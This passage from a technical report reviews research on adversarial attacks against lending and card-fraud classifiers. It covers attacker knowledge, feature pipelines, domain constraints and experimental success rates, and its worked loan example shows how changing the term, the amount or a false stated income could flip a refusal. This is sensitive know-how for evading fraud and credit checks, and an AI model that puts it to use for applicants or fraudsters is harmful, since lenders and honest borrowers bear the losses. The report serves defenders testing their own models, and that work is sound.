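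### Formulas and histories in FRAUD-RLA

Lunghi and colleagues built their threat model for stolen and cloned payment cards. Each payment has raw features, such as the amount, the card's brand and the merchant's country. The fraud-detection system adds aggregate features, which it computes from earlier payments with the same card or at the same terminal. From the attacker's side, a transaction has three parts:

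x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩.

The controllable features x_c include the payment amount. The known features x_k, such as the card number, are visible to the attacker but fixed. The unknown features x_u include the history of previous transactions. In each round, the attacker sees x_k, chooses x_c and submits the payment. The system evaluates all three sets of features and either blocks the payment or lets it through. The attacker learns only this decision. The next payment has new values of x_k and x_u.

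The paper distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that most threat models treat as one. Feature knowledge means knowing how the system computes its features. Data knowledge means knowing the values of those features for a given card, which requires the past payments of both the card and the terminal. For example, a fraudster may know that the system compares each payment with the card's average over the last month, but without that month's payments they don't know whether 200 euros will look large.

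Lunghi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features, following the old rule in computer security that a defence should not depend on secrecy, since any secret may leak. They make an exception for the trained weights, which they assume the attacker does not know. This is partly because the weights change over time, and partly because they doubt that an attacker could steal them, for example by deceiving staff, often enough to threaten the system at scale.

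Lunghi and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks data knowledge because it is hard to obtain. Earlier studies of attacks on a fraud detector named BankSealer assumed that the fraudster could read past transactions by installing malware on the victim's device. That is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, and it limits how many cards one fraudster can attack. If the system also uses features based on the terminal, the fraudster would need to control the terminal as well. Lunghi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore the cardholder's habits when they first used a stolen card. This fits their assumption, but fraudsters who could get the history and had never needed it would behave the same way.

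The split makes sense because an attacker has to obtain some items more often than others. A leaked formula works for every card until the lender changes the pipeline. Weights also work for every card, but only until the next retraining. A card's history is useful only for that card.

The threat model assumes that the attacker knows the formulas, but the attack does not use them. It learns from x_k and the yes-or-no answers, and in most tests it did better than attacks that imitate genuine payments. Those results would therefore also apply to a fraudster who knew nothing about the feature engineering.

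The three-part division has no place for a feature that the attacker can move without knowing its value, because such a feature is neither purely controllable nor purely unknown. FAIL covers these features in its lower left group. Lunghi and colleagues concede that a fraudster could in principle adjust the aggregate features at will, but point out that this would take complete knowledge of the formulas and of all earlier transactions. A fraudster does need that knowledge to set a feature to an exact value, but needs much less to push it in the right direction.

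People who apply for loans in their own name know their income, their debts and roughly how often they have applied for credit, which is most of the data behind the lender's features about them. They usually don't know the formulas that turn this data into features. FRAUD-RLA assumes the attacker knows the formulas but not the data, so its assumptions don't suit these applicants. The assumptions fit well enough when a thief applies in someone else's name.

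### Four attackers

The answers to the six questions vary from person to person. The entries below are judgements about typical cases, and a particular lender may have reason to change them.

| | First-time applicant | Broker who has seen many decisions | Former employee | Organised fraud group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Obvious features only | Many, by inference | Most, as of the last day at work | Many, if it has a source |
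| Formula | Perhaps a public ratio | Rough rules | Exact for the features they worked on | As good as its source |
| Current value | Own finances, but no peer data | Whatever the client discloses | None without access to records | Good for accounts it built, poor for stolen ones |
| Constraints | Those visible on the form | Combinations that cause queries | Most, including the data checks | Some, by trial |
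| Weights | None | A sense of what matters most | Possibly an old version | None without an insider |
| Training data | None | Past decisions, seldom repayments | Seen at work | Public or stolen data |

A first-time applicant resembles the textbook black-box attacker, but probably knows their own recent applications, which many better-informed attackers don't. If the lender's count of recent applications is 1, the applicant probably knows about that application but doesn't know that the lender keeps a count.

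A broker who has watched the lender approve and refuse hundreds of clients can learn that three applications in one quarter usually lead to a refusal, and so discover that v exists and roughly what its formula is. In the notation of Biggio and Roli, the broker has X̂ and perhaps ŵ. The broker's records differ from the training data, because the lender trained its model on whether people repaid, while the broker mostly sees whether they got the loan.

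How much a former employee knows depends on the job. Someone who built the pipeline, unlike someone who answered the telephone, can write down the formula for v from memory. This knowledge can go out of date. If the lender revises its model as often as Fannie Mae has announced revisions, weights from last winter may already be wrong. Formulas tend to last longer, although lenders change them too. Even a former employee who knows exactly how the lender computes v has no current values, such as how many applications a stranger made this month.

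An organised group can combine these people's knowledge by paying a former employee for the formulas and a broker for experience of recent decisions. Its knowledge of current values depends on whose names it uses. A group using stolen identities has to guess at v, like the fraudster at the start of this section, but one that opened and ran the accounts itself knows their history and may lack only the peer median and the current weights. A threat model with a single entry for "organised fraud" would miss this difference.

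### What published attacks assume

The systematic review by Dyrmishi and colleagues found 61 distinct attacks in its 53 papers and recorded the attacker's knowledge for each.

| Label | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 32 | 52% |
| White-box | 23 | 38% |
| Grey-box | 6 | 10% |

Most of the attacks are black-box, which at first seems encouraging for anyone who wants realistic experiments. Most of these black-box attacks query the target model, and the others rely on a surrogate. The five finance papers contain seven attacks, all of which the review classes as black-box and query-based.

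But the labels describe access to the model. An attacker who meets the review's definition of black-box has no access to the model's internals and can still know every engineered feature. The attack on BGL BNP Paribas's overdraft model is one of the seven, and its label is correct because its search does not look inside the random forest. However, the search starts from a customer's complete feature vector, changes some of the features and checks the result against the domain constraints. In terms of the six questions, this attacker lacks the weights and the training data, but knows that the features exist, what their current values are and what constraints hold between them.

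The scenarios used to introduce attacks can be equally misleading. Ballet and colleagues open with a loan applicant, but the review lists their attack as white-box, so the applicant would need access to the internals of the bank's model to carry it out.

Researchers give even less attention to whether an attacker would know the constraints. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, 28 of the 53 papers take relations between features into account, and 19 of these enforce them explicitly. In 14 papers the researchers wrote the constraints by hand from knowledge of the field, and in five they extracted them automatically from data. Both methods are reasonable for producing valid records, but the first gives the simulated attacker an expert's understanding of the table, and the second gives it a copy of the data to learn from. A real attacker would have to obtain one or the other.

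The review excluded attacks that operate before software has extracted the features into tabular form, so it cannot show how often researchers have tested an attacker who lacks the feature table altogether. A loan applicant has to start at that earlier stage.

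## How a changed input alters the engineered features

A change to an application passes through two calculations before it can affect the decision. The feature pipeline, written φ, turns the raw input x into a vector of engineered features. The model f then classifies that vector, so the decision is

f(φ(x)).

When an attacker replaces x with x′, the lender's software computes the features φ(x′) and the decision f(φ(x′)). In most lending systems, φ also uses records from outside the application, such as earlier applications and other people's loans. If H stands for these records, the decision is f(φ(x, H)). H can change between two submissions of the same form.

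### What the pipeline computes

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, by a team mostly from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, classifies engineered features by the data used to compute them. (The paper uses f for the pipeline, but this report uses it for the model.) Row-wise features are computed from a single record, for example by dividing one field by another, reading a country from a telephone number or looking up a location from a zip code. Anyone with the formula and the record can calculate how a change to the record will alter the feature.

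An aggregate feature depends on other records as well as the altered one. For example, if a feature counts a card's payments in the last 24 hours and a fraudster delays a payment by three hours, some earlier payments drop out of the window and others may enter it. The count also depends on how the pipeline groups records. A fraudster who switches to a fresh card resets the count to 1, along with every other feature grouped by card. A lender groups records by person, so a thief who applies under a different stolen identity replaces one person's whole history with another's.

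The pipeline can also compute features from other engineered features. A common one is the z-score, which measures how unusual a payment is for its card:

z = (amount − average amount) / standard deviation.

Changing the amount changes the numerator. If the pipeline includes the new payment in the average and standard deviation, they change too, sometimes with odd results. Suppose a card has past payments of 40, 50 and 60, and a fraudster tries either 90 or 900.

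| New payment | z-score if the statistics include it | z-score from earlier payments only |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.60 | 4.90 |
| 900 | 1.73 | 104 |

In the middle column, a payment ten times as large looks hardly more unusual, because it raises both the average and the standard deviation that the pipeline divides by. With four payments, this z-score cannot exceed 1.73. A fraudster who knew the formula would know that a large payment looks little more suspicious on this feature than a moderate one. The lender can prevent this by leaving the new payment out when calculating the average and standard deviation.

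### A second application

The invented applicant asked for 12,000 over 24 months. The risk score 2r + 0.1v + 0.25a came to 1.20, and the lender approves only scores below 1.15. Suppose the applicant guesses that repayments relative to income matter, and applies again the next day for the same amount over 30 months. The instalment falls from 500 to 400, and r falls from 0.400 to (700 + 400) / 3,000 = 0.367. If the other features stayed the same, the risk score would be 1.133, and the lender would approve.

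But the lender has recorded the first application, so v rises from 1 to 2. This adds 0.1 to the risk, while the longer term subtracts only 0.067. The score is now 1.233, worse than before.

| Application | r | v | a | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: 12,000 over 24 months | 0.400 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.200 | Refused |
| 30 months, as the applicant expects | 0.367 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.133 | Approved |
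| 30 months, as the lender computes it | 0.367 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.233 | Refused |
| 48 months, as the second application | 0.317 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 | Approved |
| 9,000 over 24 months, as the second application | 0.358 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.142 | Approved |

A 48-month term lowers r enough to offset the higher count if the applicant requests it on the second application. If the applicant tries 30 months first and fails, the 48-month request becomes the third application, with v = 3 and a risk of 1.233 again. A term of 29 months would have been enough on a first application, but the shortest that works on a second is 44 months. A 36-month term or a false income of 3,600 would also have succeeded on a first application, but both fail on a second, with risks of 1.189 and 1.167 respectively.

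Asking for 9,000 lowers both r and the hidden feature a. An applicant who knew the weight on r but did not know that a existed would predict only a little more than half of the improvement.

### From features back to an application

An attacker with a copy of the model could work in the opposite direction, first choosing a feature vector that the model approves and then looking for an application that produces it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. The paper studies Android malware, where the attacker has to deliver a working program. Its "problem space" is what this report calls the input space.

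φ usually has no inverse, because different inputs can produce the same features and some feature vectors correspond to no input. Suppose the attacker wants r to be 0.35, which gives a risk of 1.10 when v = 1 and a = 1.2. An income of about 3,429 would produce this ratio, but so would existing repayments of 550 instead of 700, so the ratio alone doesn't determine the input. If the applicant can change only the term, no application produces exactly 0.35, because 34 months gives 0.351 and 35 months gives 0.348.

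Many experiments skip this step and write 0.35 into the table. The result is a record that contradicts itself.

| Field | Value in the edited record |
|---|---|
| Existing monthly repayments | 700 |
| Monthly instalment | 500 |
| Monthly income | 3,000 |
| r as edited | 0.35 |
| r as the pipeline would compute it | 0.40 |

The model receives only r, v and a, and nothing is wrong with those three numbers by themselves. It would approve the loan. The contradiction shows only if some other software compares r with the fields used to compute it.

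Aggregates are harder to map back to raw payments. The Feedzai team considers an attack that raises a card's 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12. To match the new count with real payments, someone would have to move the timestamps of several other payments into the window, and each move would change every other aggregate that includes those payments. There may be no set of timestamps that produces all the required values.

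The search is easier if φ is differentiable. As Pierazzi and colleagues explain, an attacker can then pass the model's gradient back through φ to the raw inputs, even if φ has no inverse. The ratio r is differentiable. Raising the stated income from 3,000 to 3,100 lowers the risk by about 0.026, and the gradient gives nearly the same figure. A count like v changes in whole steps and has no useful gradient, so attackers have to try changes to the input and observe the results. Our applicant did this, at a cost of 0.1 per attempt.

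### Side effects

Pierazzi and colleagues describe the gap between the intended features and the actual ones with an extra term. Let T be the change to the real object, δ the change in features that the attacker wanted, and η whatever else moves because the object has to remain valid:

φ(T(x)) = φ(x) + δ + η.

They call η the side-effect features. In their Android attack, the attacker gives malware a feature found in harmless apps by copying the relevant code from one of them. That code needs its parameters and supporting classes to run, and these add other features. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attacker. The same addition can also have different side effects in different programs.

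For the second loan application, with the features in the order r, v, a, the attacker wanted δ = (−0.033, 0, 0) but also got η = (0, 1, 0). Another applicant might have an old record that drops out of the 90-day window on the same day, leaving v unchanged and η zero, but the form doesn't show whether this is the case.

An attacker who cannot predict η can aim for a wider margin. The expected score for the 30-month loan, 1.133, was only 0.017 below the threshold, and any increase in v would have made the attack fail. Pierazzi and colleagues show that the most confident attack in feature space is always at least as confident as its real counterpart. But if an attack only just crosses the boundary, the side effects could move its score in either direction.

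"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" lists four constraints that a real attack must satisfy, and they carry over to lending fairly well. The attacker can use only the available transformations, which for a loan applicant means changing the fields on the form. The change must preserve whatever made the object worth having, so a fraudster who reduces the loan to 50 has gained little. The altered object must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive preprocessing, which is any automatic cleaning of the input before it reaches the model. For example, Fannie Mae's underwriting software restores a car loan that the borrower left out.

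### When a feature-space test is enough

Feature-space experiments are still useful. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under suitable constraints, which they call Ω. If no such attack exists against a lender's model, the lender is therefore safe from real ones too. The paper also gives a sufficient condition for a real attack, which is that a feature-space attack exists and the attacker knows, for every feature change that Ω permits, a real change that produces exactly that result. Images come close to meeting this condition, but loan applications don't, because changing the loan amount changes both r and a. If the condition holds for only some features, an attacker can restrict the search to those. In the invented model, for example, changing stated income changes only r.

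The guarantee depends on Ω permitting every change that a real input can make to the features, and it is easy to draw Ω too narrowly. Suppose a tester freezes v and a because applicants can't set them, and lets r fall no lower than 0.38. The lowest risk within these limits is 0.76 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 1.16, so the tester concludes that nobody in this applicant's position can get approval. But if the applicant had asked for 10,800 at the start, r would have been 0.383, which is within the limit, and a would have been 1.08. The risk would then have been 1.137, low enough for approval. Freezing a made the test less realistic by excluding this application, because a is a derived feature that changes with the amount requested.

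### Propagating a change through the pipeline

A lender owns φ and can run it on an altered application. This is easy for one application, but a simulated attack may try hundreds of alterations on each of many thousands of records, and each alteration may require searching the payment history again. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* makes this practical with a method that alters only raw fields and updates the engineered features exactly where that takes little computation and approximately elsewhere. The paper tests the method on online card payments from a payment network, with about 250 engineered features that experts had designed for a production system.

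The software applies the changes to a payment in a fixed order:

1. It changes categories and plain numbers, moving fields that belong together as a group. A new latitude comes with a matching longitude, for example, so that the payment doesn't take place in the sea.
2. It shifts the time of the payment and updates the aggregates.
3. It changes the amount and updates the aggregates again.
4. It resets the aggregates if the attack involves a different card.

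Sums are easy to update exactly. Suppose a card's payments over the last hour total 1,200, including the current one of 100. If the attacker reduces the current payment to 50, the software subtracts the difference to get 1,150, without rechecking the other payments. Ratios and similar second-order features can then be recalculated from their formulas. In the loan example, v and r can also be updated exactly, because the lender adds 1 to the count for a new application and recalculates the ratio.

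Changing a payment's time takes the most computation, because it changes which payments belong to the window. For aggregates over many records, such as a large shop's payments in the last month, the team use a look-up table that divides time into bins of, for example, one hour and stores the aggregate's average value for each bin. If an attack moves a payment from Monday morning to Tuesday evening, the software looks up the value for Tuesday evening. This assumes that adding or removing one payment makes almost no difference, which is reasonable for a shop with thousands of payments. The method would also suit the peer median in the loan example, which may drift over the months but hardly changes with a single application.

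The assumption fails for a card with only five payments, where adding or removing one can change the aggregates substantially. For these low-volume aggregates, the team train regression models. They take real payments, shift each one several times by between a minute and a week in either direction, and compute the resulting aggregates exactly. The models learn to predict those aggregates from the original record and the length of the shift. The team draw the shifts on a logarithmic scale so that short shifts are as well represented as long ones. After training, the software can estimate the effect of a delay without using the payment history.

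Some of the regression models predicted their aggregates poorly. The team discarded those aggregates after checking that the fraud classifier did about as well without them. This keeps the simulation accurate but changes the system under test, so a company that still uses the discarded aggregates in production can't assume that its own model would respond to attacks in the same way. Even with these approximations, random-search attacks that could shift the time took four times as long to run as those that couldn't, so the team left time shifts out of some comparisons.

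An approximation error can also turn a refusal into an apparent approval, especially near the threshold. The lender can catch these errors by running the real pipeline on the attacks that succeeded in simulation, which are far fewer than the attempts.

### Where the change enters

Someone could interfere at three points: the applicant, the pipeline and the model. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) makes this division for software that detects phishing websites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. An attacker may change the web page, interfere with the preprocessing that extracts features from it, or change the features as they reach the model.

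For the loan applicant's score, these would be writing a different term on the form, tampering with the job that counts recent applications, and replacing r = 0.40 with 0.35 just before it reaches the model. Anyone can attempt the first, but the other two require access to the lender's systems. Someone with that access may have simpler options, such as changing the decision directly.

Apruzzese and colleagues criticise researchers for crafting attacks in feature space without considering what an attacker would need to carry them out, but they also show that such attacks can be useful. They tested 12 attacks across the different spaces. Their realistic attacks reduced detection by a statistically significant 3–10%, though some detectors showed no significant loss against the most realistic ones. These results concern websites and provide little evidence of how much a loan applicant could achieve.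 Lenders can still benefit from stating where each simulated change enters, as the paper does, because an experiment that edits r tests a model against an insider, even if it is presented as a test against applicants.

### Domain constraints

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a feature vector computed from a real object satisfies all domain constraints by construction. If an applicant overstates their income, φ divides by the false figure, so the resulting ratio is consistent with it.

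Violations therefore have two main sources. Someone may have edited the feature vector after the pipeline produced it, as in the record with r = 0.35, or the raw records may already conflict, as when an applicant reports a monthly income of 3,600 but their bank account shows a salary of 3,000. The pipeline will compute a consistent ratio from whichever income it uses, so finding this conflict requires comparing the two incomes rather than checking the ratio. A lender that wants to stop false applications should check the raw inputs for consistency, and use checks on engineered features mainly to find tampering and faults in its own software.

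Researchers who edit feature vectors have to supply the constraints themselves. They accept this because altering real objects instead takes more computing time and a separate set of transformations for every field. Simonetto and colleagues wrote a small language for expressing these constraints. It covers limits on one feature, arithmetic relations between several, lists of allowed values, and combinations of these with "and" and "or". A rule can also refer to a feature's original value, so researchers can specify that the feature may rise but not fall.

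Each rule becomes a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies it and grows as the record moves away.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A = B | the absolute difference between A and B |
| A ≤ B | A − B if this is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Both of two rules | the sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules | the smaller penalty |

The edited loan record has a penalty of |0.35 − 0.40| = 0.05. An attack can subtract the total penalty from the quantity it maximises, so that it searches for a consistent record that produces a wrong decision.

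For the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues identified 94 limits on single features and 10 relations between features, seven of them non-linear. One relation is the formula for a loan's monthly instalment I, given the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

A loan of 12,000 over 24 months at 1% interest a month requires a monthly instalment of 564.88. If an attack lowers the instalment to 450 without changing the amount, term or interest rate, the instalment is 114.88 too low and the record is inconsistent. A standard gradient attack from image recognition, which does not account for such relationships between features, produced no consistent loan records.

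Simonetto and colleagues also tried using constraints as a defence. They added new features, each recording whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average. An attacker who moves one of the original features across its average must also flip the new one. On the loan data, this reduced the success rate of their strongest attack on a neural network from 97% to 80%. But the attacker in this experiment edits feature vectors. When an applicant changes a form, the lender's pipeline recomputes the new features automatically. Any protection against applicants would have to come from how the extra features change the model's decisions, which they did not measure.

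### Learning the constraints from data

Writing constraints by hand takes someone who knows the data well. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) obtain them automatically with a method from database research. Structure constraints cover the type and permitted values of a single feature, while relation constraints cover several features together. The structure constraints usually come with the feature definitions. To find the relation constraints, they use FastADC, a program that mines a table for denial constraints.

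A denial constraint states that certain conditions never hold together for a pair of records. For two loans in the Lending Club data, one could write:

not (same amount, same rate and same term, but different instalments).

To keep the mining fast, Ben-Tov and colleagues allow only comparisons of a feature with the same feature in another record. The program can therefore learn that a larger loan on the same terms never has a smaller instalment, which follows from the instalment formula, but it can't learn the formula itself. It also tolerates exceptions in up to 1% of the data, so that one badly entered record doesn't rule out a good constraint.

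Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a set of mined constraints by its completeness and soundness. Completeness is the share of genuine test records that satisfy every constraint in the set. Soundness is the share of deliberately corrupted records that violate at least one. They corrupted the records by breaking four rules that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Under one of these rules, the outcome of the previous contact must be "unknown" if the bank has never contacted the client before. The results below are for a dataset that records which clients buy a bank's services. Valiant's algorithm is an older mining method that allows no exceptions.

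| Source of the constraints | Number | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| FastADC, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| FastADC, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| FastADC, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the medium set as the best compromise for their attacks, but none of the sets in the table would work as an automatic check on a lender's applications. The medium set rejects about 12% of genuine records. The small set rejects fewer than 1% but misses over 90% of the corrupted records.

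A regularity in past data need not be a rule. Another of the four hand-written constraints requires students to be single and no older than 35. In the bank's data, 99.8% of records satisfy it, but a married student of 40 can still apply for a loan. The instalment formula has no such exceptions, but a lender has little reason to mine its own formulas, since it wrote the software and already knows them. Mining makes more sense for an outsider with a copy of the data, or for a researcher working with a public table whose documentation is incomplete.

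Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether satisfying mined constraints makes an attack feasible in reality. They took 11 real phishing websites and tried to rebuild each page by hand to match the feature values the attack proposed. With the best variants of the attack, they could do this and still evade the detector for about 55% of the sites. Adding the mined constraints brought no improvement over an attack that simply changed as few features as possible. The mined constraints captured coarse relations, such as a web address having at least as many characters as digits, but missed subtle ones between the proportions of different kinds of link. Eleven websites is a small sample. A plausible explanation, which would apply to tables of all kinds, is that an attack that changes fewer features has fewer relations to break, including relations nobody has written down.

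### Dependent features without a known formula

An attacker may know that one feature depends on others but not how. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) handles this case by training a regression model on genuine records to predict each dependent feature from the remaining columns. Whenever the attack changes those columns, the model predicts a new value for the feature. The paper uses this method on intensive-care records, where some clinical scores depend partly on measurements missing from the table.

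Itzhakev and colleagues have only the correlations to work from, unlike the team at Feedzai, which knew the formula and turned to regression for a faster way to apply it. They also assume that the dependent features don't depend on one another, and leave circular dependencies for future work.

On the loan data, the method would probably estimate a well, because an attacker with a leaked table would soon find that a is proportional to the requested amount. It would estimate v badly, because an applicant's recent applications have little to do with the amount, term or income on the form. The regression would replace the applicant's true count with one typical of similar people. The resulting record would look ordinary, but the lender would still compute v = 2.

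Itzhakev and colleagues also propose two tests of whether an altered record is coherent. The first, class-specific anomaly detection, trains a separate detector on the genuine records of each class and compares an altered record with the class the model assigned to it. A refused application with a few small changes may look normal among all applications but unusual among the approved ones. The second test uses SHAP, which divides a model's prediction into contributions from each feature. The test flags a record if any contribution falls outside the range found in genuine training records of the assigned class.

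Both tests covered attacks that had succeeded. Two of these, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, query the target model repeatedly, while others prepare the altered record on a surrogate model and submit it once. The table shows the share of altered records that two standard anomaly detectors flagged, at settings where they also flagged up to 5% of genuine records.

| Data and attack | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
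|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, boundary | 95–97% | 50–78% |
| Intensive care, HopSkipJump | 20–30% | Rarely above 10–15% |
| Intensive care, surrogate with influential features | Below 30% | Below 30% |
| Video quality, surrogate | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |

The SHAP test was even less predictable. On a dataset of Twitter users, it flagged between 22% and 100% of the altered records, depending on the attack and the model, while on the intensive-care data it usually flagged fewer than 7%. Attacks that queried the model many times were mostly easier to detect than those built on a surrogate model, so the tests are weakest against an attacker who prepares on a surrogate and submits one application.

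None of the three datasets concerns lending, so a lender would have to measure the false alarms on its own approvals. If it approved 500 loans a month and the detector flagged 5% of the genuine ones, staff would have about 25 extra cases to review each month. Honest borrowers who barely qualified would probably be overrepresented among them, since they look least like the typical approved customer.

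## What attacks have achieved in experiments

Researchers have attacked a bank's overdraft model, neural networks trained on public loan records, simulated card payments and a working fraud-detection system. The attacks' success rates range from 0% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the attacker could know, see and change, and in whether the researchers counted an inconsistent record as a success.

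### The overdraft model in Luxembourg

Ghamizi and colleagues began with three of other researchers' published attacks. One changes the features until enough decisions inside a decision tree flip to change its output. The team applied it to each tree in BGL BNP Paribas's random forest in turn. The other two, PGD and CW2, use a model's gradients, which a forest does not have, so the team trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked the network instead.

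| Attack | Flipped the decision | Flipped it with a consistent record | Average distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree attack | 74.86% | 0% | 10.64 |
| PGD, using a surrogate | 17.30% | 0% | 0.10 |
| CW2, using a surrogate | 80.00% | 0% | 0.37 |

Every altered record broke at least one domain constraint, including those from PGD, whose changes were about a hundred times smaller than the tree attack's.

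The team then adapted the tree attack to the constraints. The new version left the 30 immutable features alone, kept each value within its limits and recalculated any feature that depended on a changed one. Starting from 4,000 correctly refused overdraft requests, it flipped 25.85% of the decisions and produced a consistent record in 0.20% of cases, but never did both for the same request. A search that aimed only for consistency found no consistent records, although it accidentally flipped the decision from 57.15% of its starting points. Its records were often very far from the originals, and the team suspected that consistent records were easier to find near the originals.

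Their own method, CoEvA2, builds on this idea. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a group of candidate records, discards the worse ones, recombines the rest and makes random changes, over thousands of rounds. It changes only the 16 mutable features and gives each candidate x a score that combines four objectives:

score(x) = α·p(x) + β·d(x, x₀) + γ/m(x) + δ·c(x).

Lower scores are better. Here p(x) is the probability that the forest assigns to refusal, the correct answer, and d(x, x₀) is the distance from the original request x₀. The third term falls as the requested amount m(x) rises, and c(x) is the average penalty for broken constraints. The constraint penalty has the largest weight because an inconsistent record is useless to the attacker. But CoEvA2 allows inconsistent candidates during the search, since it may have to pass through them to reach consistent ones.

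Ghamizi and colleagues counted an attack as a full success if the record was consistent, the forest approved it and the overdraft was worth more than 1,000 currency units. They also tested the attack without some of its objectives.

| Objectives used | Consistent | Approved | Both | Both, and worth over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| All except distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
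| All except amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| Constraints only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |

The best-known figure from this study, 8.45%, therefore applies to an attacker who wants a worthwhile sum. The success rate was 18.79% for an attacker who would accept any wrongly approved overdraft. Seeking a worthwhile sum made the attack harder, but when it worked, the requested amount rose to the maximum the system would authorise, so a lower maximum would have reduced the possible loss even without a better model.

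The study also reports more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples, from about 340 starting points. That is nearly 40 per starting point, and CoEvA2 keeps a group of 40 candidates, so most of the examples are probably small variations on a few hundred attacks. The share of starting points that yielded a valid example is therefore more useful to a bank than the total.

This attacker knew the complete feature vector and the constraints, and also saw the forest's class probabilities for every candidate, whereas a real customer sees only an approval or a refusal. The experiment shows what an attacker could do without being able to change 30 of the features, but not what one could do if any of them were hidden. It also assumes that a request the bank rightly refused is still a bad risk after the changes, which is plausible when the amount goes up but less certain for some other changes.

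Ghamizi and colleagues then retrained the forest with 4,000 successful adversarial examples labelled as refusals and ran CoEvA2 again from 4,000 new starting points. This time it found no valid attack. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the same attack had supplied the training examples, and someone who knew about the retraining might search differently. The study also gives no accuracy for the retrained forest, so it is unclear whether honest customers would have faced more refusals.

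The team proposed that the bank run the retrained forest alongside the original and treat a request as suspicious if the original approved it but the retrained one refused it. In all other cases, the bank would follow the original. This limits the harm from a badly retrained model to extra reviews.

### Taking knowledge away

Outsiders cannot repeat the Luxembourg experiment because the bank's data are confidential. The first version of *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) tests a related attack on the public Lending Club loans. The attack uses MOEVA, a genetic search that, like CoEvA2, tries to cause a wrong decision while keeping the change small and meeting the constraints, but has no objective for the loan amount. The full attack, CAA, first tries two gradient attacks that need less computation, then runs MOEVA only on the loans where those fail.

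The team tested it on three kinds of neural network for tabular data, RLN, TabTransformer and VIME. The attacks started from loans that had ended in default and that the network correctly refused. The ten scenarios are five levels of access, A to E, each with and without domain knowledge. Domain knowledge here also includes the features' limits and which features are immutable.

The table gives robust accuracy, here the share of defaulting loans that the network still refused after the attack. The first figure in each cell is for an attacker with domain knowledge and the second is for one without.

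| Scenario | Access to the model | Data | RLN | TabTransformer | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 68.1% | 70.6% | 66.6% |
| A | Full | Training set | 0.1% / 54.2% | 13.5% / 67.1% | 6.6% / 65.5% |
| B | Queries | Training set | 0.6% / – | 15.0% / – | 26.9% / – |
| C | None | Training set | 18.5% / 67.3% | 23.1% / 68.6% | 28.2% / 66.1% |
| D | None | A tenth of the training set | 30.9% / 67.9% | 22.6% / 70.0% | 36.6% / 66.6% |
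| E | None | Other data from the same distribution | 23.1% / 68.0% | 20.0% / 69.1% | 28.9% / 66.3% |

Attacks often succeeded even without access to the target model. In scenario E, the attacker had never seen the target or its training data and prepared the attack entirely on a surrogate. With domain knowledge, this attacker still overturned 57% to 72% of the correct refusals, depending on the network. Attackers with the full training set did little better than those with similar data.

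The figures for scenario E are probably too high for an attack that uses one bank's data against another, because the substitute data in the experiment followed the same distribution as the target's. Two banks may lend to different people, record different columns and define default differently.

Domain knowledge mattered much more. Without it, the attacker in scenarios C, D and E overturned fewer than 3% of the correct refusals. The team conclude that an attacker "absolutely needs" domain knowledge. That is true of an attacker who edits finished feature vectors, because the experiment counts every inconsistent record as a failure.

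An applicant filling in a web form has less need to know a table's rules, because the pipeline keeps the engineered features consistent, but doesn't know how the answers affect the score. The large gap between the two figures in each cell mostly reflects the value of knowing the rules, so it isn't evidence that uninformed applicants are harmless.

In all ten scenarios, the attacker has every feature of each loan, including those that Lending Club controls. The least informed attacker trains a surrogate on the same columns.

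Scenario B has a smaller problem. The team defines the attacker as seeing only the model's yes-or-no decision, but MOEVA uses the model's probabilities. The results for B therefore overstate how well an attacker would do if they learned only whether the lender approved the loan.

The study also tested adversarial training, with cheap examples that ignored the constraints. For two of the networks it worked very well.

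| Network after adversarial training | No attack | Scenario A | Scenario E |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 70.7% | 66.1% | 70.3% |
| TabTransformer | 74.5% | 70.8% | 73.9% |
| VIME | 65.4% | 14.7% | 40.0% |

*The attackers in this table have domain knowledge.*

This supports the retraining result from Luxembourg, since consistent adversarial examples may not be necessary. But the same procedure left VIME highly vulnerable to attack, which ordinary testing would not have revealed. Before adversarial training, the three networks were almost equally good at ranking bad loans above good ones, scoring between 0.714 and 0.719 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A lender therefore has to attack its own retrained model to find out whether the training worked.

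The figures without an attack also cover only the loans that defaulted. A model can catch more of these by refusing more applicants. RLN and TabTransformer both refused more defaulting loans after adversarial training than before, but a lender would also want to know how many good borrowers they refused.

### Taking control away

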